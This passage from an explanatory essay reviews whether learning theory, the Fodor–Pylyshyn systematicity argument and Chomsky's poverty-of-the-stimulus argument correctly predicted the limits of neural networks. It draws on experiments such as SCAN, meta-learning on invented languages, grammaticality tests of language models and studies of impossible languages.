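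Small weights cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues had already found that preprocessing a set of digits halved a model's error while the overall size of its weights grew from about 220 to 390. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly could take a billion weights, more than many successful ImageNet networks had, so the old U-shaped curve may describe those networks better. Double descent contradicts the assumption that variance keeps rising with model size, but not the arithmetic of bias and variance. As Zhao explains, variance can rise sharply near the peak and fall again beyond it.

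### True theorems, bad forecasts

Blum and Rivest's theorem is about the worst case. It means that any fast training method will fail on some sets of examples (if, as nearly everyone believes, NP-complete problems have no fast solution). It doesn't show whether sets of photographs or English sentences are among them. It also assumes a fixed network, whereas an engineer whose network won't train can use a bigger one.

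The capacity bounds failed as forecasts for a different reason. They are upper limits on error, and an error rate of 14% is consistent with a limit of 574%. A limit that loose doesn't show whether a network will perform well or badly, but many people took the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Bruce Edmonds built on, is a more general limit on learning. Averaged over all conceivable tasks, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not seen. Suppose a task labels three tomatoes ripe or unripe, and training reveals two of the labels. Of all the conceivable tasks that fit those two labels, half make the third tomato ripe and half unripe, so either guess is right half the time. This rules out a method that learns without assuming anything about the world. But as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, it leaves room for a method that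 does well on the tasks people actually face, which are a tiny and very orderly part of all conceivable tasks. Random labels are much closer to the theorem's average task, and the networks trained on them did perform at chance on unseen cases.

At least one leading theorist remembers taking the pessimistic reading seriously. Aaronson's blog post *On being wrong about AI* (2023) asked who in 2010 had foreseen the AI boom. Misha Belkin, of the double descent paper, answered in a comment, "Of course not". He wrote that theorists then believed they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory suggested such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". He now thinks they vastly overestimated both their understanding of statistical learning and the complexity of the human brain. This is one person's memory thirteen years later, but it fits what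 Vapnik and Geman published. No theorem had done more than suggest that such progress was impossible.

### What theory explains now

Theorists can now derive the double descent curve exactly for simple models, such as linear regression and networks with fixed random features. For the networks people use in practice, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) concludes that a complete theory "remains elusive". Some newer bounds depend on the weights that training found, and a few give non-trivial guarantees for large networks. But *Position* (2025) argues that many of the quantities theorists use to explain generalisation are fragile.

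Researchers also disagree about where the helpful bias comes from. A popular answer is that gradient descent favours simple solutions. *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer", and if so, much of the bias comes from the network's design or the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the random-label result as an unsolved puzzle, ten years after Zhang and colleagues published it.

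Engineers have mostly gone ahead without an answer. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that deep learning has few theories that make predictions far from the conditions in which they were developed. Developers instead rely on regularities found through experiments, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computation.

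## Can a neural network combine known parts as systematically as people do?

People who understand "John saw Mary" also understand "Mary saw John", even if they have never heard it before. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity: whoever can think or understand one combination of parts can also handle its rearrangements. They argued that nothing about neural networks gives us reason to expect it. This problem differs from the one that worried learning theorists, which was how networks would handle new cases of the same kind as the training cases, such as more photographs of cats.

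### The argument of 1988

With "saw" in place of their own verb, "loves", the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can understand "Mary saw John", and anyone who can think the first thought can think the second.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The only explanation on offer is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
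4. A connection between two units in a network means only that one sends activation to the other. It does not make one a part of the other, so a network can represent the first thought and be unable to represent the second.
5. Therefore the mind, at the level psychologists study, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps in their grammar. They do have gaps in their vocabulary, since someone can know the word "cat" but not "deciduous conifer".

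A network might represent "John saw Mary" with two units, one for John as the person who sees and one for Mary as the person seen. Representing "Mary saw John" would take two other units, which the network might not have. Its reasoning could have gaps too. It might conclude that John went to the store from a sentence saying that he and one other person went, or that he and three others went, but not from one saying that he and two others went.

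An older argument against networks assumed that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists could deny. The argument from systematicity relies only on short, ordinary sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn were even willing to bet that animals' thinking is systematic, so that an animal able to learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

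They did not say that a network could never behave systematically. They accepted that one could build a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, out of a network, and they did not object to networks as an account of how the brain processes symbols. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. Their networks are inadequate as a theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematicity, and are not an alternative to symbols if they explain it by implementing a symbol system.

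Fodor and Pylyshyn also guessed that networks might account for whatever part of cognition consists of statistical inference, though they doubted that this was much. Their doubt about human cognition is still in dispute, but anyone who took it as a guide to engineering would have greatly underestimated what statistical inference could do, because language models learn by predicting the next token.

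### Smolensky's vectors

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, argued that a network's representations can have parts. The example above gives each combination of person and role its own unit, but a network can also represent John across many units and use the same units for Mary. The method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) multiplies the numbers for each person by the numbers for that person's role and adds the results.

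Suppose the vector (1, 2) represents John and (3, 1) represents Mary, while (1, 1) represents the role of seer and (1, −1) represents the role of seen. Four units then represent the whole sentence.

| Unit | John as seer | Mary as seen | "John saw Mary" | "Mary saw John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person number × first role number | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| First person number × second role number | 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
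| Second person number × first role number | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person number × second role number | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

No unit stands for John, but the network can still compute who saw whom. To find the seer in "John saw Mary", it multiplies the units' values by the numbers for the seer role and adds the results in pairs. The first two units give 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the last two give 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Half of (2, 4) is (1, 2), which is John. The same steps applied to "Mary saw John" give (3, 1), which is Mary. A network that can represent one sentence this way can also represent the other.

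Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objected that these vectors encode the same tree structures that a symbolic theory uses. That puts Smolensky on the second horn of the dilemma, because his network then implements a symbol system. As Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) recall in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Smolensky agreed with his critics that symbol systems get systematicity almost automatically, whereas a connectionist has to work for it. His construction proves that a suitable network exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

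### Marcus and the fourth digit

The psychologist Gary Marcus, later a prominent critic of deep learning, framed the problem as one of rules with variables. A person who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", infers "frum" without knowing what either word means. Marcus (1998) argued in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that the networks popular at the time could not learn to extend such universal rules beyond the range of their training examples.

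Gary Marcus gives an example in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A network learns to copy four-digit strings of zeros and ones, but every training string ends in 0. Marcus found that people given 1111 answer 1111, while a standard network with hidden layers outputs 1110.

This happens because backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation that passes through it. The fourth input is always 0 during training, so the weights leaving it never change. The target for the fourth output is also always 0, so the network learns to keep that unit off. What it learns about copying the other three digits doesn't help, because each output unit has its own weights. Marcus pointed out that 1110 is not an unreasonable answer, since every training string ended in 0, but people see a different rule.

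Marcus's argument is sound for networks of this design. It does not directly apply to a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about the first digit can also help with the fourth. Marcus did not claim that all networks had this limit. He thought a design that implemented operations on variables might avoid the problem, and his book outlines several ways neurons could implement them.

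### Learning to jump twice

Later experiments on modern networks were larger. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. The commands use only 13 words and the translations only six actions, and each command has exactly one correct translation.

One of the commands is "jump opposite left after walk around left". "After" means that the second half is carried out first. "Walk around left" means turning left and then walking, repeated four times, for a total of eight actions. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The correct answer is therefore eleven actions long and ends with the jump.

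Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and trained each version five times. They held back different commands for testing.

| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
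| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The last test is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The training data included the command "jump" many times, but only alone, and included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. Anyone who knows what "jump", "run" and "run twice" mean can work out "jump twice", but the networks almost never could.

Lake and Baroni found a likely reason inside one network. They measured how similar its internal states were for different commands, on a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored no higher than 0.15 with any other command. The network had not learned that jumping is the same sort of thing as running. It did much better with "turn left" because the left-turn action also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". Even so, it could carry out "jump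 right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

With eight combinations of "jump" in the training set, accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. So the networks could generalise, but they needed many more examples than a person would. A small translation experiment had a similar result. After a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

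### Training a network to recombine

In 2018, Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many tasks with similar rules, so that it would have to learn what the tasks had in common. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) and also gave people the same test, which earlier researchers had rarely done.

Twenty-five participants saw 14 instructions in an invented language, each with its answer in coloured circles, and then had to answer ten new instructions. For example, "dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. To answer "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a participant has to apply "blicket" first and then "kiki", which moves blue to the front and gives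 blue, green, red, green.

The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It received the solved examples and a new instruction as one long input, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. It had been trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own invented language. Memorising the meaning of "dax" was useless because the word could mean something else in the next episode, so the network had to learn how to get meanings from the examples.

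| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave each word one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them. When it instead gave its most probable answer each time, the best of ten training runs got every item right.

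The similar error rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lake and Baroni trained the network to imitate human mistakes by mixing wrong answers of these two kinds into the training data, at about the rate at which people gave them. The correct answers are more impressive, because the test language combined rules in a way that was not in the training data, though each rule was of a kind that was. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another network that, after training on many tasks, learned to handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

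The method also solved the "jump" test in SCAN, with an error rate of 0.22%. But its error rate was 100% on SCAN commands with longer answers and on new sentence structures in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new task resembles the training tasks, but cannot by itself take a standard network further. In their abstract, they made the stronger claim that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

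### Twice, thrice and nine times

Two groups of critics reanalysed the 2023 network and found failures that the original test had missed. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation combine operations in a way that already occurred in training, if one ignores which word or colour goes with which meaning. The network could therefore have done well on those languages partly from memory.

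Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on each question. In the language where it did worst, it was right only 41% of the time. That language had separate words for "twice" and "thrice", and the only example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice". The network often treated the two words as if they meant the same thing. A person would at least suspect that they had different meanings.

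Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the language from the human experiment and changed only the questions, generating 100 new ones and trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always answered 51 of them correctly, got 24 right for only some assignments, and never got the other 25 right.

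If "zup" means yellow and the examples show it only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN, the network could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". The correct answer is six yellows, even if the network puts the two halves in the wrong order. If the first word is "wif" instead, the correct answer is three yellows followed by green, yellow, green, which the network gave for only 46% of the assignments. Another 24% of its answers fit a different way of grouping the words. Its accuracy was 62% when the held-back colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, though the rules treat all colours alike.

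The network had more difficulty with repetition. The rules in the training languages only produced answers two to eight circles long. The network could learn a word that meant "repeat twice", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any rules of length four. These networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training included both shorter and longer rules.

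These results refute the claim that the network is perfectly systematic. It is harder to say whether it is less systematic than people, because nobody gave people the new questions, and people had made mistakes in about a fifth of their answers to the old ones. Still, it is hard to imagine a person who can repeat a colour three or five times but not four. The failures are also weak evidence about neural networks in general, because this one is thousands of times smaller than a typical language model and was trained only on coloured circles and eight invented words.

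### Language models

A language model also works out new tasks from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. But according to Goodale and Mascarenhas, GPT-4 got only 58% on the 2023 task when Lake and Baroni tried it. They take this as evidence against the idea that broad training on text produces systematic behaviour. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

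One relevant change is that newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Woydt and colleagues blamed part of the small network's trouble on having to answer in one go, with no chance to propose a rule, check it against the examples and correct it. They described the training of language models to reason in steps as an important breakthrough in this direction. (How many operations a transformer can combine without such steps is a separate question, which theorists have studied.)

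The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, reported by Williams, is much stronger evidence of systematic combination than any score on coloured circles. The proof is written in Lean, where "a is less than b" and "b is less than a" are different statements made of the same parts, and the checking program rejects a proof that confuses them. A system with the gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn described would fail early in such a proof. The finished proof leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show that the model is right every time. But people also check their work, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never claimed that people make no mistakes.

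### Three claims and their scores

People who cite the 1988 argument often run together three claims, and the evidence is different for each.

The strongest claim, that neural networks cannot be systematic, is false. Smolensky's construction was a theoretical counterexample, and the "jump" test shows that training can get a network to combine a new verb with modifiers it has already learned. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not make this claim, though Lake and Baroni's 2023 summary of their argument, that networks "lack this capacity", makes it sound as if they did. Marcus came closer, but he limited his claim to a particular class of networks, and he was right about that class.

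The critics were correct in their more modest claim that networks are not systematic by design. Lake and Baroni's own results are the best evidence for it. A transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong with ordinary training, while the same basic design got 0.22% wrong after training on many tasks. The design allows both outcomes, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said it would, and the training determines which one occurs. In practice, a network without the right training needs many examples of each new word. However, it was a mistake to infer that networks could behave systematically only if someone built that ability in.

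The remaining claim, that networks do not explain why human thought is systematic, is still unresolved. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate it with a language of only four sentences, such as "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". A speaker could use this language perfectly by memorizing all four. But if every speaker knew all four, memorization would not explain why nobody knew just three. They argue that a network that has merely learned to behave systematically does not explain this either.

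A connectionist can reply that learning explains why people are systematic. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions, and that they get better at learning words as they grow. If children are constantly rewarded for recombining what they know, we should expect them to become systematic adults whatever the brain's design. This proposal is reasonable but still unproven, since Lake and Baroni admit that children do not learn by anything like the procedure used to train their network. If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that animals also think systematically, the proposal would have to explain that too.

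Symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either. A symbol system can accept "Ann sees Bob" and reject "Bob sees Ann" if it has a rule about who may come first. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge this, but answer that such a system needs an extra rule, so symbols are systematic by default. That is a fair point about simplicity, but it does not explain why human brains ended up with the simple rules.

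Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted from the start that a network might pass a test of systematicity, so no test score can settle this last dispute. Their first premise would be in doubt if someone understood "John saw Mary" but could not understand "Mary saw John". A network that explained systematicity without implementing symbols would count against their conclusion, but the two sides have never agreed on what such a network would look like.

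## Can grammar be learned from examples without innate knowledge?

Since the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children could not work out the grammar of their language from what they hear unless they were born with some knowledge of what grammars are like. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The argument is about children, who hear at most about ten million words a year. Language models train on thousands of times more text than that, and they write grammatical English although nobody programmed grammar into them. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argued that the models' success discredits Chomsky's whole way of studying language. He had circulated a draft in 2023, and linguists began to reply that year.

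### Which verb moves?

The standard example is how English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question. "The boy can dance" becomes "Can the boy dance?" A child who hears many such pairs might conclude that the first auxiliary verb (a word like "can", "is" or "will") moves to the front. But a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary fits these pairs equally well. The two rules give different results only when another auxiliary comes before the main clause's auxiliary, as in "The boy who is singing can dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who singing can dance?", and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Can the boy who is singing dance?"

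Children rarely hear questions like the last one. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, cite an estimate that sentences of this revealing kind make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. Yet in a 1987 experiment, children between about four and a half and six formed such questions correctly 80% of the time, up from 38% among younger ones. The argument then runs as follows:

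1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited and noisy, and it fits many wrong rules too.
3. Children reliably find the right rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner with the same input could do so.
5. Therefore children have an innate bias, specific to language, that leads them to the right rule.

Most of the dispute is about what the input contains. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, point out that counting the sentences that reveal a grammatical rule can understate or overstate the evidence for it. A learner might pick up the rule from other, uncounted sentences, or it might dismiss a few revealing ones as noise. Until recently there was no way to check, because no general-purpose learner could handle a realistic amount of language. The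 inference from insufficient input to innate knowledge of grammar is also open to question, since an innate bias could help with grammar without being specific to it.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem that many people took as mathematical support for Chomsky. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner hears sentences from the language one at a time, eventually hearing all of them, and after each one it guesses which language it is. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

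Suppose one language contains only the sentence "ha", the next contains "ha" and "ha ha", the next also contains "ha ha ha", and so on. One more language is infinite and contains all of these sentences. A speaker who wants to defeat the learner starts by repeating "ha". The learner must eventually guess the first language, or it would fail on that language. The speaker then adds "ha ha" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses the second language, then adds "ha ha ha", and so on forever. Over time the speaker utters every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess, so it fails on that language. A learner that jumped to the infinite language early would fail on one of the finite ones, because no later sentence could show that its guess included too much.

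The theorem depends on several assumptions that do not fit children or language models well. The learner gets only positive examples, so nobody tells it that "ha ha ha" is wrong. Gold showed that much larger classes of languages become learnable with such corrections. The learner also has to succeed on every language in the class and against every order of sentences, including one designed to make it fail. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) explains that Gold also proved that all computable languages become learnable if a suitable kind of computable process generates the order. And the learner's final guess must be exactly right, whereas a language model only has to assign roughly the right probabilities.

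Kodner and colleagues still think learning theory supports Chomsky. Gold's learner has unlimited time, and the methods that can learn every computable language need impossible amounts of data or computation. A learner with limited data therefore has to favour some languages over others. This is true, and the no-free-lunch theorem has a similar consequence, but neither result shows that the preference has to be about grammar. Piantadosi recalls a syntax textbook that claimed to prove parts of syntax innate by arguing that nobody can learn an infinite system. Lan and colleagues defend Chomsky's argument without relying on that inference, and note that most learning algorithms infer an infinite language from finitely many examples.

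### Chomsky on statistics

Neither Gold's theorem nor the argument about children implies that a machine with a library of text cannot learn grammar. Chomsky came closer to claiming this in his remarks about statistical models. In 1957 he made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. He argued that a statistical model would treat it and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, since probably neither had ever occurred in the language. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. Piantadosi notes that later statistical models did distinguish the 1957 sentence from its reversal.

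Piantadosi also quotes an objection that a child cannot learn a billion parameters because childhood lasts only a hundred million seconds. The objection assumes that each parameter needs its own evidence, but in backpropagation a single sentence can adjust every weight in the network. The objection would also apply to the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, far more connections than the genome could specify.

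By 2012 Chomsky was making a different complaint. He imagined feeding endless videos of the view from a window into a huge computer, which might then predict what happens outside better than any physicist. He said this would be no substitute for physics because it would bring no understanding. Anyone who holds this view can accept that language models write perfect English and still deny that we can learn anything about language from them.

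### Piantadosi and his critics

Chomsky's followers have proposed many innate principles, including limits on which words can move and rules for what a pronoun can refer to. Piantadosi mainly argues that language models learned grammar even though engineers built in none of these principles. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, and it moved the right "is". He concluded that the models essentially settle the poverty-of-the-stimulus question, but added that it would be important to see how they do with human-sized amounts of text.

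Kodner and colleagues replied that this qualification concerns the main point in dispute. Children speak mostly grammatically by about age three or four, after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words a language model is trained on. Kodner and colleagues considered language models about as relevant to human language as aeroplanes are to the flight of birds. They also disputed that networks start without biases. When researchers trained several network designs on data that fitted both a rule about sentence structure and a rule about word order, transformers learned the structural rule, while some other designs learned the word-order rule. Nobody fully understands where such preferences come from.

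The linguist Roni Katzir was another early critic. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, restates his main objections. People can tell that "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is wrong even though it sounds natural, but a language model outputs only how likely a sentence is. People also struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" because it overloads their memory, even though they know the rule. Katzir and his colleagues see no such distinction between knowledge and memory limits in models, and no reason to think that more time would help a model with such a sentence. The last point is less convincing now that models can write out intermediate steps before answering. Their remaining objection, which they have tested, is that models do not learn what children learn from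 the same input.

Piantadosi suspects that most of a model's training text goes into learning about meaning, and that learning syntax alone might take much less. If so, a model trained on as many words as a child hears should do well on grammar, even if it knew little about the world.

### Sentences with two gaps

Lan and colleagues looked for constructions that English speakers judge confidently but seldom hear. "I know who you talked with yesterday" has a gap after "with", where the person's name would normally go. A gap inside the subject of a clause usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon". Removing "you" leaves a second gap and makes the sentence acceptable. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" is about someone whom John will annoy by talking to them. Sentences with "and" behave similarly. "I know who John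 met recently and is going to annoy soon" is acceptable, but adding "you" after "annoy" makes it ungrammatical.

Each model was given the beginning of such a sentence, up to "annoy", and passed if it assigned a higher probability to "soon" than to "you". Lan and colleagues tested seven models on thousands of sentences. By their estimate, the smallest training sets matched ten months of a child's experience and the largest 36,540 years. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did best, passing on 40.9% of sentences with gaps inside subjects and 71.6% of sentences with "and". No other model scored above 18.1% on the first kind or 30.1% on the second, so most of them usually gave the ungrammatical version a higher probability.

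This might only mean that "you" is a very common word, so Lan and colleagues also compared each sentence with one such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon", where "you" is correct. A model now passed if its preference for "soon" was stronger after "who" than after "that". Most scores rose, but only the two models trained on the most text, each on the equivalent of more than 10,000 years' worth, did convincingly well.

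These failures could come from the networks rather than the text. To test this, Lan and colleagues took a transformer that had learned from 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, about eight years' worth of language, and retrained it after adding 200 simple examples of a construction. On the more lenient test, its score rose from 56.7% to 97.2% on sentences with "and", and from 14.4% to 65.5% on gaps inside subjects. They tentatively concluded that the original text was too poor to teach the pattern. But they retrained the network only once, and the added sentences came from templates similar to those in the test. They also acknowledge that a better learner might find indirect evidence in Wikipedia that this network missed.

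Ziv and colleagues repeated the test with eight models and added another rule. "Who did you say loves Sue?" is fine, but most English speakers reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?" In a sample of 11,308 things adults said to children, the bad pattern never occurred. The acceptable pattern in "Who did you say that Sue loves?" occurred only twice, so a child can't learn much from the absence of the bad one. Meta's Llama 3.2, which had trained on the equivalent of about 821,000 years of language exposure, was the only model that usually chose correctly on any of these constructions. Ziv and colleagues used only the stricter kind of comparison, so the frequency of particular words may explain some of the failures.

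### Ten million words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. Its larger collection has 100 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard, and its smaller one has 10 million. Ziv and colleagues tested a model trained on each, and both usually assigned higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences.

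Yang and colleagues ran a broader test, training small transformers on transcribed speech, film subtitles and simple stories after removing every sentence that directly showed the right rule. They left the 100-million-word set unfiltered because young children hear fewer words than that. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted an answer as correct when the model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

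| Training text | Questions | Reflexives | Islands | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7% | 52.8% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| 50 million words | 53.8% | 65.1% | 72.2% | 84.9% |
| 100 million words | 51.9% | 73.1% | 81.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-2's training text | 78.7% | 77.5% | 95.1% | 43.6% |

"Reflexives" tests whether the model treats "The boy said the girl likes himself" as wrong. "Islands" are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong. The last column tests the rule that "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot be shortened to "Who do you wanna laugh?" GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, did badly on it, probably because "wanna" is rare in written text.

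Yang and colleagues emphasise that the small models scored above chance in every category, even with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. This counts against the view that such learning is impossible without innate grammar. But on question formation, the textbook case, the models barely beat guessing and did not improve with more text. GPT-2 did much better. It has the same design as the larger of these models but trained on far more text. GPT-5.4, a much newer OpenAI model, scored above 90% in every subcategory of the test.

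Children improve faster than the transformers did. Their scores on reflexives rise from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the transformers reached only 73.1% with 100 million words. The comparison is rough because the children spoke or acted out sentences, whereas the transformers were tested by comparing probabilities.

Putting the revealing sentences back into the training text made no consistent difference. This suggests that their rarity was not the main thing that limited the models, which complicates both sides' accounts.

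### Languages no human speaks

If people have innate grammatical biases, some languages should be very hard or impossible for them to learn, while a learner without such biases might learn them easily. In 2020 Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on altered versions of natural language, such as text with the word order reversed. The networks learned the altered versions about as easily as the unaltered language.

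Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull linked to this result in a 2023 New York Times article about ChatGPT. They wrote that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", which they took as a sign that the programs lack real intelligence. Piantadosi found it ironic that critics who had once stressed how hard grammar is to learn from examples were now complaining that the machines learned too easily. The two complaints are compatible if the machines need far more data than children but can learn a wider range of languages.

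Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the 2023 claim in 2024 by training GPT-2 on English and on a range of altered versions. GPT-2 learned English most efficiently, and they concluded that the claim was wrong. They measured learning by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Jia, Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-2 and some larger models in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026). The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on a matching version of ordinary English.

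| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | not reported |
| Reversed from a random point onward | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker placed four words too late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Shuffled in a fixed order for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Shuffled at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

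Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objected that only the shuffled languages had been much harder for GPT-2 in the 2024 study. They were defending their own earlier result, but their objection is good. No learner could predict the disorder that random shuffling adds, so difficulty with it doesn't show a preference for human grammar. The fixed shuffles create a separate scrambled language for each sentence length, which is a lot to learn. Reversing a sentence loses no information, and it made the language only slightly harder for GPT-2 to learn.

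The linguist Tim Hunter raised a different problem in 2025. Chomsky claims that human grammar depends on how words group into phrases, but Hunter argued that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with ones based on such groups. In the ordinary version of their marker test, for instance, the marker comes directly after the verb, and a model can learn that without grouping words into phrases.

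Other researchers asked whether the result holds outside English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv and colleagues, 2025) tested English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. Models often learned the impossible version of a language more easily than the real one. Reversing sentences from a random point made English, Italian and Russian harder to learn, as Kallini and colleagues would predict. But fully reversed Italian was easier than real Italian, and swapping the first and third tokens of every sentence made all four languages easier.

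The type of network also seems to matter. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that small GPT-2 models learned English better than reversed English or a version that placed "not" according to whether the number of words was odd or even. An older kind of recurrent network learned all three about equally well. This may help explain why the 2020 and 2024 results differed, but it can't fully explain it, since Ziv and colleagues also used transformers.

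Jia and colleagues concluded that the gap between possible and impossible languages shrinks as models grow. Their table partly supports this, but the larger models had already learned ordinary English before they were given the altered versions, so their task was more like an adult learning a word game than a child learning a first language. Among the Qwen models, the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from half a billion to seven billion weights and fell only in the largest model.

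Taken literally, the 2023 claim of "equal facility" by Chomsky and his co-authors is false, because some impossible languages are harder for models to learn. But the claim was closer to the truth than the opposite view, that language models share people's preferences among languages. It is hard to judge how close, because nobody has tested whether a child could learn a language like reversed English. Piantadosi complains that linguists have never established which languages are impossible for people, and several supposed universals of human language have turned out to have exceptions.

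### Machines and children

A neural network can learn English grammar from examples, without anyone building grammatical rules into it. The transformer's design may well favour some patterns over others, but engineers chose it because it worked, not because it followed a linguistic theory. Chomsky's 1957 claim about what statistics could not capture was wrong. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument should not count as a failed prediction about machines, because it concerns a learner with a child's experience. People went wrong only when they applied it without that condition. The claim that models learn impossible languages too easily does not describe a limit on their abilities, since a network that could also learn English with its word order reversed would still have learned English.

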